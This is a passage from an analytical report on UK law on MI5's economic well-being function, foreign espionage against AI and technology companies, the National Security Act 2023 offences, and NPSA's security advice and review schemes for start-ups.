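A function only allows MI5 to take an interest in something. To intercept a telephone call or an email, MI5 also needs a warrant. Section 20(2)(c) of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows a warrant on economic grounds only if the economic interests are "also relevant to the interests of national security", and section 20(4) requires the information sought to relate to the acts or intentions of persons outside the British Islands.

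Parliament set the same two conditions for the agencies to hack a particular computer or phone. For bulk interception, which collects communications in large quantities, national security must always be one of the grounds. Obtaining communications data, the record of who contacted whom and when, requires the link to national security but not the overseas connection.

| Function or power | Wording requires a threat? | Link to national security? | Must concern persons outside the British Islands? |
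|---|---|---|---|
| MI5's economic function | Yes | No | Yes |
| MI6's economic purpose | No | No | Yes |
| GCHQ's economic purpose | No | No | Yes |
| Interception warrant on economic grounds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Communications data on economic grounds | No | Yes | No |

The Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014, which Parliament passed in a week, added the link to national security, and the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 kept it. Before 2014, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 allowed interception to safeguard economic well-being without mentioning national security. According to Lib Dem Voice's *What they said about RIPA at the time*, Charles Clarke, a Home Office minister, told MPs that the 2000 Bill contained "a tight series of definitions", though he conceded there was room for argument about the phrase "economic well-being".

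Two senior MPs disagreed about how much this changed. Jack Straw, a former Home and Foreign Secretary, said it altered the law, because economic well-being had until then been a sufficient ground on its own. Sir Malcolm Rifkind, who chaired Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, said a European directive had linked economic well-being to national security since the 1990s and Britain had applied it through a code of practice. Both can be right, since Straw was describing the statute while Rifkind was describing how the code applied the directive.

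Open Rights Group suspects that the agencies had been interpreting the old economic well-being ground broadly, and mentions press reports that GCHQ intercepted foreign politicians' communications at the 2009 G20 summit. These reports are weak evidence because GCHQ could have relied on national security, which in GCHQ's case includes foreign policy.

The link to national security matters when a threat is purely economic. If a cartel of foreign companies secretly raised the price of computing for every British business, MI5 might have a function under section 1(3), but it could not intercept the cartel's emails on economic grounds unless the scheme also affected national security.

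The 2014 reform did not apply to every covert power. Section 5 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* allows warrants for entering or interfering with property to help MI5 carry out "any of its functions". On paper, a minister could therefore authorise MI5 to break into the cartel's London office even when tapping its telephone would be unlawful.

The law on agents who commit crimes also kept an unqualified economic ground. Labour peers tried to remove it from the Bill because trade unions feared that agents might use it to disrupt industrial action, the Morning Star reported. MI5 would still have to stay within section 1(3), which does not cover a purely domestic strike.

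### A foreign state buys a hidden stake

Suppose the American parent sells a tenth of the example laboratory to an investment fund in Jersey that a foreign government secretly backs. The deal gives the fund a seat on the board and a monthly technical report.

The fund is in Jersey, which is part of the British Islands, but the government behind it is outside them, and the purchase carries out that government's intentions. Section 1(3) would apply if the stake could help the government obtain the model weights, or use the laboratory against British customers, on a scale that would hurt the national economy. The secrecy would be good evidence of a threat, since an honest investor has less reason to hide. A foreign state fund that bought the same shares openly, with no access to the technology, would probably not be a threat.

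The national security function would very likely apply too, which would provide the link to national security needed for interception. Ministers have separate powers to screen investments.

MI5 would need to know who owned the fund, where the money came from and what the investor was entitled to see. If the monthly report showed how much of the research was done by AI, MI5 would have a reason to find that out, because the foreign government would learn it too. MI5 would have no similar reason to read internal records that the investor could not access.

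### The American parent moves the research abroad

In the second case the parent decides to close the London research group and move the work to California, because running one site is cheaper than running two. The move is lawful, and no government has asked for it. But hundreds of people lose their jobs, and Britain loses one of the few places where anyone builds advanced models.

The parent company is a person outside the British Islands and the harm might be nationally significant, so the function applies only if an ordinary business decision can be a "threat".

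There is a reasonable argument that the economic well-being function can cover actions that are neither hostile nor unlawful. The Act does not say that the action must be either, and ministers referred to adverse developments as well as hostile actions. Hurd's oil example fits this reading, because a producer that sent its oil to a better-paying customer could leave Britain short without intending any harm.

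This reading seems too broad. Foreign companies regularly open and close British sites. If every closure that eliminated enough jobs counted as a threat, MI5 could investigate the boards of a large part of British industry. That is hard to reconcile with Hurd's statement that the function concerned foreign affairs, not domestic ones. Elwyn-Jones also reminded the Lords that, under *Leander v. Sweden*, the law must give people an adequate indication of when the authorities may secretly interfere with their private lives. Few company directors would guess from section 1(3) that a plan to move an office could justify surveillance.

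MPs came close to raising this problem in March 2000, just after the German carmaker BMW had decided to give up Rover, its British subsidiary. One wondered in committee whether BMW's decision would count under the economic well-being test, but accepted that the minister would not speculate.

No court appears to have settled the point. The narrower reading is probably right, and an ordinary decision by a foreign parent company is not a threat just because it is expensive for Britain. Coercion would change the answer. If the American government ordered the parent company to cut off British banks and hospitals from its models in order to win a trade dispute, that would probably fall under section 1(3), which has no exception for allies.

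MI6 would have less difficulty with the original decision, because it would not need to find a threat. It could argue that early warning of the closure was in Britain's economic interests, but spying on an American company for that purpose would seriously risk damaging relations with Britain's closest intelligence partner. Either agency would still need a national security link to intercept the parent company's emails on economic grounds.

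Even on the wider reading, MI5 would mainly need to know what was moving and when. The pace of the research would matter only if it helped explain the move, for instance if AI now did so much of the work that the parent company no longer needed a London team.

### A foreign rival hires the whole team

A company in Singapore offers triple pay to the forty people who build the laboratory's training systems, and thirty-five of them accept. The laboratory may lose a year's progress.

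A rival hiring away a company's researchers does not meet section 1(3) on its own. The researchers and the rival are free to agree terms. The loss falls mainly on one company, and MI5's job does not include safeguarding that company's lead over a competitor.

If the rival had asked the new recruits to bring the model weights with them, the laboratory would have a case for the police, and MI5 might have one too if a foreign state was involved. The case is harder if a foreign government openly pays for the recruitment to leave Britain without experts in the field. If those forty people were most of the country's specialists, the effect could be national, and the foreign government would intend it. But the scheme would not be secret, unlike the theft of technical secrets that Hurd described. It is unsettled whether section 1(3) covers such a scheme, though the deliberate aim of weakening Britain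 makes it a stronger case than the parent's cost-cutting.

### The laboratory's own advances threaten British jobs

In the last case, the London team builds a model that can do most of an accountant's work, and British firms start replacing their staff with it. Tens of thousands of people may lose their jobs.

*Berrehab* suggests that employment is part of a country's economic well-being, and the numbers are large enough to matter nationally. It is less clear that the country as a whole would be worse off, because the firms would save money and their customers might pay less. MI5 does not need to resolve that, because the laboratory and the employers are in Britain and section 1(3) therefore does not apply. MI5 could not use it to ask how soon the next model would be ready or how much of the research AI was doing. Mackay told the Lords that MI5 could not do what the statute did not cover,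 whatever ministers or the public might want.

If the American parent's board in California decided when to release the model, someone could argue that the threat came from outside the British Islands after all. That argument has the same weakness as the one about moving the research, since selling a useful product is an ordinary business decision. It is weaker still because British employers would choose to replace their own staff.

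The overseas limit has an odd result here, much like the one Bennett complained of in 1989. MI5 would have a weak argument for investigating a San Francisco company that sold the same model to the same British firms, because the company would be a person outside the British Islands. It would have no argument for investigating a wholly British laboratory whose model put the same accountants out of work.

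## Foreign espionage against British technology companies and MI5's response

Despite the doubts about escaped models and closed offices, MI5 is clearly entitled to act when a foreign state steals technology from a British company. It also discusses this work in public far more than it used to. In July 2022 McCallum and Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, jointly addressed business and academic leaders at MI5's headquarters. McCallum told them that most of what the Chinese Communist Party threatened was "not, so to speak, my stuff. It's yours" (MI5, 2022).

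Few of the documented British cases involve an AI company. Most of the evidence comes from aerospace and engineering firms and from universities, but the same methods would work just as well against an AI laboratory.

### How foreign states get at technology companies

The simplest method is to approach someone online as a recruiter. McCallum described a British aviation expert who answered such a message from a company run by Chinese intelligence officers. He went through what looked like a normal recruitment process and travelled twice to China, where his hosts entertained him. They then asked him for detailed technical information on military aircraft and paid him for it.

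In November 2025 MI5 warned Parliament about two LinkedIn profiles, "Amanda Qiu" and "Shirly Shen". Mishcon de Reya's *The spy who LinkedIn'd me* (2025) explains that such approaches begin with freelance work and offers of money or travel, and that the people behind these profiles wanted commercially sensitive material, among other things. The following June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a bulletin about Chinese military intelligence. Winnipeg Free Press' *Five Eyes alliance warns that China is targeting personnel* (2026) reports that Chinese officers were posting bogus jobs on LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork and then pressing candidates for non-public information. China's embassy in London called the warning a fabrication. The bogus jobs were for foreign policy and defence analysts, but AI engineers are easier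 targets in one way, because genuine recruiters write to them so often that a false one does not stand out.

Foreign intelligence services can get a company's secrets from an employee who already has access, without having to break in. The best-known British example is Michael Smith, an electronics engineer who had worked for GEC and was jailed in 1993 for spying for Moscow. The clearest AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a San Francisco jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China. Russia now has fewer officers in Europe to recruit people like Smith in person. McCallum said in October 2026 that the expulsion of 1,000 officials from embassies had left Russia relying on local volunteers and criminals, Reuters reported. A laboratory's security staff therefore can't assume that someone approaching employees on Russia's behalf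 will be Russian.

Hackers can break into a company's network without a willing employee. In 2022 McCallum said that three hacking groups, which the British government had linked to China's Ministry of State Security, had attacked a wide range of government and commercial targets. He also said that in May of that year MI5 had disrupted a sophisticated threat to important aerospace companies, which he did not name. In August 2025 the NCSC and agencies from twelve other countries named three Chinese technology companies that had enabled a cyber campaign (NCSC, 2025). Hackers in a laboratory's network may therefore be employed by a private contractor, which makes it harder to show which government they are working for.

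Foreign companies sometimes buy the technology they want. Smith's Harlow, a British precision engineering firm, signed a deal with a Chinese company, Futures Aerospace, in 2017. Futures paid £3 million for quality control procedures and training courses, the first of three agreed technology transfers. After Smith's Harlow had shared more of its intellectual property, Futures abandoned the deal, and the British firm went into administration in 2020. McCallum used the case to show that a buyer does not always need secret methods. He did not say that the Chinese government had directed the deal, and the facts he gave would also fit ruthless commercial behaviour.

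Start-ups face a similar risk when they raise money. LBC's *MI5 warns of sharp rise in foreign states trying to steal secrets* reports that in October 2023 MI5 and its allies warned them to be careful of investors whose money they could not trace, and of contracts that could permanently move their intellectual property offshore. An AI start-up short of computing power may be tempted by an investor who offers it cheaply.

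The best-documented British case involving AI concerns research partnerships. On 30 September 2026 MI5 issued a public espionage alert about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), which it said had very strong ties to the Ministry of State Security. More than 100 academics based in Britain had contributed to projects the institute funded, on subjects including AI, cybersecurity and steganography, the hiding of information inside other data. According to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026), MI5 assessed that the institute existed mainly to fund research that improved the ministry's technical ability to spy. The Chinese embassy called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated".

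China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026) reports that MI5 believes it has clear evidence that sensitive information reached Chinese intelligence, and that some of the academics also received Chinese honours. MI5 has not published the evidence. It accepts that many of the academics acted in good faith, because the institute had obscured its links to the ministry. An AI company that sponsors doctoral students or publishes papers with a university could also find the institute among its partners.

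### What MI5's figures measure

In July 2021, McCallum said MI5 had seen more than 10,000 disguised approaches by foreign spies to people in Britain over five years, the South China Morning Post reported. At the joint address a year later, he said MI5 was running seven times as many investigations into Chinese activity as in 2018.

In October 2023 the heads of the Five Eyes domestic security agencies appeared together in California. McCallum told the BBC there that Chinese spies had tried to contact more than 20,000 people in Britain online. The Independent's *MI5 boss says Chinese espionage in UK on ‘epic’ scale* reported that MI5 was trying to alert tens of thousands of companies that might be vulnerable. That figure is an estimate of how many firms might interest a spy, whether or not they had lost anything.

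Two years later McCallum said that the number of people under investigation for state threats had risen by 35 percent in a year. In October 2026 he said that MI5's state threats caseload had quadrupled in a decade and was about as large as its terrorism work, according to Egypt Independent's *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). MI5 was also devoting more resources to state threats than it had during the Cold War. In the same speech McCallum told technology start-ups to "expect to be spied on" and to sort out their cyber security, according to Koopman's *'Expect to be spied on'* (2026).

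| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Over 10,000 in five years | Disguised approaches by spies from any country |
| July 2022 | Seven times the 2018 level | Investigations into Chinese activity |
| October 2023 | Over 20,000 | People whom Chinese spies tried to contact online |
| October 2025 | Up 35 percent in a year | Individuals under investigation for state threats |
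| October 2026 | Four times the level a decade earlier | State threats caseload |

Each row of the table counts something different, so the rows don't form a single trend. The figure of 20,000 covers people contacted online by a single country, while the figure of 10,000 covers approaches by all countries, so the change between them is not a doubling. The last two rows are also hard to compare. A caseload that quadruples in ten years grows by about 15 percent a year on average, so a 35 percent rise would be well above the trend. But a single case can involve several people, and MI5 has not said how it counts them.

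MI5 also leaves out the totals, so the 35 percent rise could be from 100 people to 135 or from 1,000 to 1,350.

MI5 decides how many investigations to open, and it can open more when it has more staff. McCallum said in 2022 that MI5 had more than doubled its previously constrained effort against Chinese activity. Some of the sevenfold rise in investigations must therefore reflect this larger effort, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise reflects more spying.

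State threats also include much besides technology theft. In October 2025 McCallum said MI5 had tracked more than twenty potentially lethal Iran-backed plots in a year, and that it was routinely uncovering attempts to arrange arson, sabotage and violence. If most of the growth came from plots like these, the number of spies interested in AI companies might have barely changed. None of the figures covers AI companies separately or shows how often an approach worked.

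MI5 has a motive for giving large numbers, because it wants companies to take its advice. Its general warning is still credible, since allied agencies describe the same methods and courts have convicted people for working for foreign states. It is sensible for a company with something worth stealing to expect to be spied on. But the example laboratory could not use these figures to estimate the chance that a spy will contact its staff this year, and nobody has published data that would allow it to.

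### How a case develops

MI5 does not publish a manual for its state threats investigations, so their usual course has to be inferred from its speeches and public alerts. Suppose a consultancy in Hong Kong messages an engineer at the example laboratory and offers her £2,000 for a short paper on how AI companies automate their research.

MI5 could learn of this case in at least two ways. The engineer might report the message to the laboratory's head of security, or through Think Before You Link, an app that MI5's advisers released in May 2022 to help people recognise false profiles. By that July, reports from its users had produced more than 100 intelligence leads. Alternatively, MI5 might already be watching the consultancy, or hear about it from a foreign partner. MI5 is said to have caught Smith with the help of a Russian intelligence officer who had defected.

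How the lead reaches MI5 affects when the laboratory learns of it. If the engineer reports the message at work, the laboratory knows before MI5 does, but if the lead comes from abroad, the laboratory may know nothing for months.

MI5 then has to assess whether the lead is worth pursuing. Officers would check whether the consultancy exists, who is behind it, whether the same profile has contacted other people and whether the engineer can copy the model weights. Many leads presumably end there, after the employee gets some advice and LinkedIn takes down the false profile.

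If MI5 officers suspect that a foreign intelligence service is involved, they can open an investigation. They would want to know who runs the consultancy, whom else it has paid and what it has received. They might use covert powers, which are subject to separate rules. The laboratory could help by searching its email for similar messages to other staff, but MI5 would have to tell it something about the case to request the search.

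MI5 has more reason not to tell the company when the suspect is the engineer herself. A manager who suddenly cut off her access could alert her and anyone she was spying for. The 1989 Act also restricts the use of MI5's information in decisions about someone's job. But the longer MI5 waits, the longer she has access to the model weights, and the company would be entitled to feel aggrieved if it found out later.

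The investigation ends in some form of disruption, which need not involve a court. When the FBI was pursuing Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who targeted aerospace companies in America and Europe, MI5 worked with his British targets to reduce the risk until the Americans could act. A US court convicted Xu in 2021. The British targets must have known about some of the danger well before the case ended, because they were helping to manage it.

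The aviation expert's case went further before anyone stopped it. McCallum described how the man had been paid for information on military aircraft, then said that MI5 "stepped in". He did not say when the expert's employer found out. If an engineer at the laboratory had reached the same stage, a warning would protect only the information she had not yet handed over.

Police action is slower and needs evidence that prosecutors can use in court. In September 2026 prosecutors charged a man with preparing to sabotage a drone factory in Swindon. A company targeted in this way will usually learn of the plot by the time the police make an arrest, because the police need its staff as witnesses and its records as evidence.

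MI5 said that its September 2026 alert was the first it had independently published to the general public. Until then, according to Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026), the authorities had usually spoken privately to senior university leaders and research managers. Wonkhe suspects that these conversations had stopped working well enough. That is plausible, because more than 100 academics were involved and a university often can't trace where a partner's money comes from. A public alert reaches everyone at once, including the foreign intelligence service. It also makes it legally harder for anyone to claim later that they did not know who was paying them.

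No law specifies when MI5 must tell a company that it is a target. The cases suggest that MI5 tells companies when it needs their help or when waiting becomes too dangerous.

By the end of the case, MI5 would know a good deal about how foreign spies approached the laboratory's staff and something about how well the laboratory guarded its systems. As in other espionage cases, MI5 would learn about the research itself only from what the spies had asked for or received. In this case, that would be the engineer's paper, if she wrote it.

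### The offences that fit the theft of AI

Britain's main law on spying is the *National Security Act 2023*. It replaced the Official Secrets Acts of 1911, 1920 and 1939 with three espionage offences, as the Home Office's *National Security Act factsheet* (2023) explains. The offences came into force on 20 December 2023.

| Offence | What the accused person did | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | Obtained or disclosed protected information for a purpose prejudicial to the safety or interests of the UK | Life |
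| Section 2 | Obtained or disclosed a trade secret without authority | 14 years |
| Section 3 | Assisted a foreign intelligence service | 14 years |

Sections 1 and 2 of the *National Security Act 2023* also require a link to a foreign state, called the foreign power condition. A person meets it if they act for or on behalf of a foreign power and know this, or ought reasonably to know it from other things they know. The condition covers conduct that a foreign power instigates, directs, pays for or agrees to, even if the link runs through one or more companies. Being a company would therefore not in itself put the Hong Kong consultancy outside the law.

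Someone acting alone can also meet the condition by intending to benefit a foreign power, and the prosecution need not show which one. An engineer who copied the weights hoping to help whichever government was most interested would therefore be covered, but one who wanted only to sell them to a private competitor would not.

Section 2 fits the theft of model weights best. A trade secret is information that experts in the field don't generally know, that would lose commercial value if it became more widely known, and that its owner could reasonably be expected to protect. The owner need not have protected it, so careless security at the laboratory would not give a thief a defence. The prosecution also does not have to prove harm to national security.

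The definition also covers much of what officials would like to know about the laboratory's research. The laboratory's logs would almost certainly meet the definition, and a single figure for the share of the work that AI does might too, until the company publishes it. Anthropic has published its figure of 26 percent, but the records behind it may still be secret.

The main gap in section 2 is that it does not cover secrets shared with consent. The offence applies only if the person was not entitled to share the secret and had no permission from someone who was. Smith's Harlow agreed to transfer its technology, so section 2 would probably not have helped it even if the Act had been in force. The section would probably also not cover a foreign-backed fund whose contract entitled it to a monthly technical report, although a court might have to consider whether consent counts when the investor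 has lied about who it is.

If the theft takes place wholly outside the United Kingdom, section 2 applies only if a "UK person", such as a company incorporated in Britain, possesses or controls the secret. If hackers in Asia copied weights from a Californian server that only the American parent controlled, they would not commit this offence, even if the London team had trained the model.

Section 1 carries the heavier penalty but is harder to apply to a private company. It protects information if someone restricts access in order to protect the safety or interests of the United Kingdom, or if it would be reasonable to expect them to. The laboratory presumably restricts access to its weights mainly to protect its business, so prosecutors would have to argue that it would be reasonable to expect such a model to be restricted on those national grounds. That would be easy to argue for a model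 that could help design a biological weapon, but much harder for one designed for accounting.

They would also have to prove a purpose prejudicial to the country's safety or interests. The Act does not define that phrase, although Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had advised defining it, according to 25 Bedford Row, a barristers' chambers. Ministers' judgment is likely to carry a lot of weight, as with "national security" in the 1989 Act.

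Section 3 is different because the information need not be secret. It covers any conduct likely to materially assist a foreign intelligence service in its UK-related activities, including providing information, goods, services or money. "UK-related" activities are those that take place in the United Kingdom, or that take place abroad and are prejudicial to the country's safety or interests. A British AI company that improved a speech recognition system for the Ministry of State Security could commit the offence without disclosing any of its own technology.

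The accused must either intend to assist or, given what else they know, reasonably ought to know that their conduct is likely to assist. Wonkhe goes slightly too far in arguing that, since the alert about CGTRI, anyone doing research with its support ought to know about its links to Chinese intelligence. The test starts from what the particular person knew, so a researcher who had never heard of the alert could still dispute this. That would be difficult for a researcher in a British university, because the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to every university head about the institute.

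None of the three offences is limited to hostile countries. "Foreign power" includes any foreign government and its agencies, with no general exemption for allies. Under the wording of section 2, an engineer in London who sent the laboratory's research logs to an American regulator without permission, meaning to help it, could commit an offence. She would not commit that offence by sending them to AISI, because AISI is part of the British government. A prosecution in the American case seems very unlikely, but the possibility is awkward for a laboratory whose parent company is subject to American law.

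### Prosecutions and the 2026 legislation

No one appears to have been publicly prosecuted under the 2023 Act for stealing AI technology, or under section 2 for stealing any other trade secret. MI5 may have stopped such thefts by other means, companies may have kept them quiet, or they may have gone undetected.

The public prosecutions concern other kinds of activity. 25 Bedford Row describes a section 3 charge over information gathering, surveillance and deception likely to assist the Hong Kong intelligence service. Egypt Independent reported that in October 2026 McCallum also referred to a case earlier that year that produced the first convictions for national security offences connected to Beijing.

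The prosecution of two men accused of spying for China collapsed in the autumn of 2025, just before McCallum's annual speech, according to the BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief*. Both men denied the charges. Prosecutors had brought the case under the 1911 Act, which referred to information useful to an "enemy", and said they could not obtain from the government the evidence they needed that China had been a threat to national security at the time. The 2023 Act does not require an enemy, so in a section 2 case over the laboratory's weights, prosecutors would need to link the theft to a foreign government but would not need a minister to describe that government as a threat.

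By November 2025, ministers wanted further powers. On the day MI5 sent its LinkedIn warning to Parliament, the UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK* promised legislation as part of a plan against spying. The National Security (State Threats) Bill followed on 9 June 2026. According to the Home Office's *New powers to crack down on hostile foreign state organisations* (2026), the bill targets organisations, including proxy groups, that carry out hostile activity for foreign states.

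The Bill's main target was Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. *MPs back legislation to ban IRGC* (The Jewish Chronicle, 2026) reported that the government's reviewer of terrorism law had found that existing counter-terrorism law did not cover the group, and that MPs backed the Bill on 17 June. By 6 July it was close to becoming law (Lempkowicz, *New U.K. Bill to ban hostile state-backed groups*, 2026). A ban would give a laboratory's lawyers a named organisation to check new investors and research partners against, but it would be less useful against a front company that nobody had yet connected to that organisation.

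On 24 August 2026 the government published amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors, including data centres, to stop using a particular technology supplier. The order could also require them to remove equipment they had already installed. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that ministers would have to name the company that received an order but not the supplier, and could forbid the company to discuss the order. If the laboratory rented space in a data centre whose operator received an order, it might learn that the order existed, but not which supplier it covered or whether that supplier's equipment had been handling the laboratory's model weights.

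## The National Protective Security Authority and how a company gets its advice

MI5 also tries to make such thefts harder by advising companies, through NPSA, on how to protect themselves. Any company can read NPSA's guidance online, but direct contact with its advisers is mainly for organisations that the government considers critical.

### From defence contractors to start-ups

During the Cold War, MI5 advised government departments, and defence contractors that held classified documents, on security measures such as vetting staff and locking papers away. It later extended this advice to power stations, telephone exchanges and other sites whose loss would disrupt the whole country. In February 2007 the government merged MI5's advice centre with a body that dealt with electronic attacks on infrastructure to form the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI). The NCSC took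 over CPNI's cyber work when it opened in 2016.

According to NPSA, CPNI focused mainly on terrorist threats to critical national infrastructure. That focus was poorly suited to preventing foreign technology theft, because a state that wants British inventions has more to gain from a university or a small company than from an electricity substation. CPNI had begun to adjust before it changed its name, running campaigns called Trusted Research for universities and Secure Innovation for young technology companies. Relocate Magazine's *Businesses warned of Chinese state interference* reported that in July 2022 McCallum told those working on AI and other advanced technology that their know-how probably interested the Chinese Communist Party, and urged businesses to contact CPNI's advisers.

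NPSA replaced CPNI on 13 March 2023. The Home Office's *National Protective Security Authority begins work* (2023) says threats now extended "far beyond critical national infrastructure" and names technology start-ups, universities and events venues among the new audience. NPSA inherited CPNI's responsibilities and campaigns, so the government was mainly expanding an existing programme. The trade journalist Mark Rowe observed that "infrastructure" had suggested pylons, motorways and banks, while "national" could mean any walk of life. After CPNI's focus on infrastructure operators, NPSA had to interest people who had never thought about spies.

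### Why advice falls within MI5's functions

No Act of Parliament created NPSA. It answers to MI5's Director General and works under the 1989 Act, according to Open Rights Group's *National Protective Security Agency*. Yet neither the Act nor the list of functions in MI5's *Law and Governance* mentions advice to companies.

The legal basis for this advice is the word "protection" in section 1(2), which sets out MI5's national security function. MI5 can protect a company's model weights by catching spies who seek them or by persuading the company to secure them properly. Advising contractors was also an established part of MI5's work before 1989, so the Court of Appeal's reasoning about implied powers supports security advice much more clearly than it supports the use of agents who commit crimes.

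NPSA's advice has to serve one of MI5's functions, so NPSA can help a start-up that a foreign state might target, but it would have no reason to advise a clothes shop on shoplifting. The Act gives no company a right to advice. Ministers set NPSA up by announcement and could merge it with another body in the same way.

### The three national technical authorities

According to NPSA's *Contact Us* (2025), the government has three national technical authorities for security: NPSA, the NCSC and the UK National Authority for Counter Eavesdropping (UK NACE). UK NACE covers technical security, which includes finding hidden microphones. At the example laboratory, the NCSC would advise on the network that holds the model weights, and UK NACE on the room where managers discuss the next model. NPSA would advise on controlling access to that room and on checking the people the laboratory hires. NPSA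 also works on terrorism with a police body, the National Counter Terrorism Security Office.

Many security problems concern both NPSA and the NCSC. If an engineer copies model weights onto a portable drive, the laboratory has employed someone it should not have trusted and given that person more access than the job needed. NPSA advises on the first problem and the NCSC on the second. The two bodies therefore produce joint guidance for technology companies, and the NCSC's website refers readers to the Secure Innovation material on NPSA's.

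The government has since added another point of contact for companies, the Economic Security Advisory Service, which the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade leads. The service collects guidance from NPSA, the NCSC and the Intellectual Property Office, and holds roundtables with businesses. Innovate UK's *Secure Innovation Security Reviews* describes it as open to companies of any size or sector.

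### Guidance, campaigns and briefings

NPSA gives most of its advice through campaigns and its website. A company can read the guidance without telling anyone, in which case MI5 learns nothing about the company.

Each campaign addresses a particular audience or problem. Protected Procurement, for example, is for organisations that buy goods and services. According to Parallel Parliament's *China Espionage* (2025), the security minister told MPs in November 2025 that NPSA would work more closely with networking sites to build on Think Before You Link, its campaign about false profiles. That could help people who never see the campaign, since a site can remove a false recruiter's profile before the recruiter reaches them.

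Other public bodies pass the advice on. *Guidance* from NSSIF, a government fund that invests in technology with national security uses, encourages start-ups to engage with NPSA on subjects such as risk assessment and insider threats. McCallum's annual speeches reach a larger audience but contain less detail. In October 2026 he warned that supply chains and manufacturing had been "designed during simpler times for maximum efficiency", as Koopman reported. An AI company could take that as a reason to examine its suppliers, but would need to get instructions from another source.

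MI5 can be more specific when it briefs a single sector. GB News' *MI5 issues major warning to British universities over threat from China* describes the largest briefing MI5 had held for higher education, and the second of its kind. University leaders heard how Chinese agents used LinkedIn to approach staff and students and offered academics money.

These briefings respond to a long-standing complaint from universities. *What's next for national* (2022), a report by the higher education think tank HEPI, found that universities wanted to reduce the risks but had little intelligence they could act on. The government had plenty but couldn't publish it. NPSA's guidance also draws on secret intelligence and has to leave out whatever would expose a source, so a company may learn that spies pose as recruiters but not which recruiter to avoid.

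### Subsidised security reviews for start-ups

McCallum admitted in 2022 that no guidance could fit every situation precisely. A small company that wants an assessment of its own security can apply for a Secure Innovation Security Review. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, runs the scheme with money from the business department, NPSA and the NCSC.

Applicants must be businesses that are registered and trading in the UK, have fewer than 250 people, and work in a sensitive field such as AI. They must also be willing to spend time, and possibly money, on improving their security. Any other small-scale public subsidy they have received must fall within a limit, normally £315,000 over three years. Innovate UK checks applications against these criteria and awards places to eligible companies in the order they apply.

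The successful company picks a reviewer from an approved list. Reviewers are security professionals with a recognised qualification, registration or NCSC assurance, and they have to complete training with NPSA and the NCSC and pass a test on the scheme. The company does some preparatory work and then hosts the reviewer on site. Using a framework that the two authorities wrote, the reviewer examines:

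- who is responsible for security, and how staff treat it
- how the company manages risks and handles incidents
- its cyber security
- its suppliers and partners

The company receives a written report with recommendations, and the reviewer follows up after six months to see what has changed. The company also gets a £300 voucher towards Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic cyber security. A review costs £3,000. The company pays £500 and the government pays the rest. The price does not include carrying out the recommendations or penetration testing, in which a specialist tries to break into the company's systems.

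An AI start-up can go through the whole process without meeting anyone from MI5. NPSA may still see the resulting report, which goes to selected people there and at the NCSC, Innovate UK and the business department. From it they would learn how carefully the start-up protects its technology. The framework's published headings don't cover what the company's models can do or how much of its research those models perform.

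The example laboratory employs several hundred people in Britain, so it is too big to apply. Headcount is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford its own consultants, but a poor guide to the damage a theft would do. A laboratory of 100 people might hold model weights that a foreign state would spend millions to get, and a £3,000 review would buy only a few days of a professional's time.

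### Who gets direct contact with an adviser

Any company can send a question through the enquiry form on NPSA's website. An adviser may then visit or keep in touch over months, depending partly on how important the government thinks the company is.

NPSA describes its "core customers" as the government, critical national infrastructure and other high-risk, sensitive sectors. It also advises on nationally important assets and events, including prominent places that terrorists might attack. Each infrastructure sector has at least one lead government department, which formally identifies the systems whose loss could severely damage essential services or have a "significant impact on national security". A company that believes it owns such a system should approach that department.

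NPSA's list of infrastructure sectors includes data centres but not AI. The company that runs the data centre where the example laboratory stores its model weights may therefore have a clearer route to an adviser than the laboratory itself. The laboratory could argue that losing the weights would meet the national security test, but because the list has no AI sector, it isn't obvious which department should decide.

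The laboratory would have a better chance if it counted as part of a high-risk, sensitive sector, and McCallum has named AI companies as targets often enough to support the claim that it does. NPSA does not appear to have published how it chooses those sectors or decides which enquiries to follow up with a visit. A large AI laboratory can probably get a meeting by asking for one, since MI5 has good reason to want to know its head of security, but a small start-up has less reason to expect one.

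### What NPSA cannot require

NPSA is not a regulator. Its advisers can't enter a laboratory uninvited, demand documents or fine a company that ignores their advice, because the 1989 Act contains no such powers. MI5 has separate powers to collect information covertly, but a need for security advice is not grounds for using them.

The review scheme is no stricter. Innovate UK says it does not issue a certificate or logo because nobody tests or audits whether companies carry out the recommendations. A start-up could truthfully tell investors that it had completed a review without having fixed any weaknesses.

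The advice is voluntary, but a funder can make taking account of it a condition of funding. ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, requires everyone it funds to take reasonable account of the Secure Innovation or Trusted Research guidance. One of its basic requirements for companies is to make someone at board level responsible for security.

Legal duties would have to come from new legislation. In October 2026 the government said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it to strengthen protection against AI risks (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). One question was how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Ministers had not decided the details, and the announcement gave NPSA no new role.

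### How many companies the advice reaches

When it launched, NPSA (2023) aimed to reach ten times as many customers by 2025. The target is hard to assess because NPSA gave no starting figure and did not define "customer", which could mean anyone who opens a web page or only a company that meets an adviser. The target was still on its website in July 2026, and NPSA does not appear to have published a result. Outsiders can't use the Freedom of Information Act to request one because the Act does not cover NPSA.

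More figures are available for the security reviews, but most describe plans. After a pilot in 2023, ministers opened the scheme to up to 500 companies in July 2025, according to the UK government's *New backing for small businesses to protect their intellectual property*. By October 2026, the plan was to support up to 1,000 companies in total by 2029, with just over 300 places in the current round. No official count of completed reviews appears to be public.

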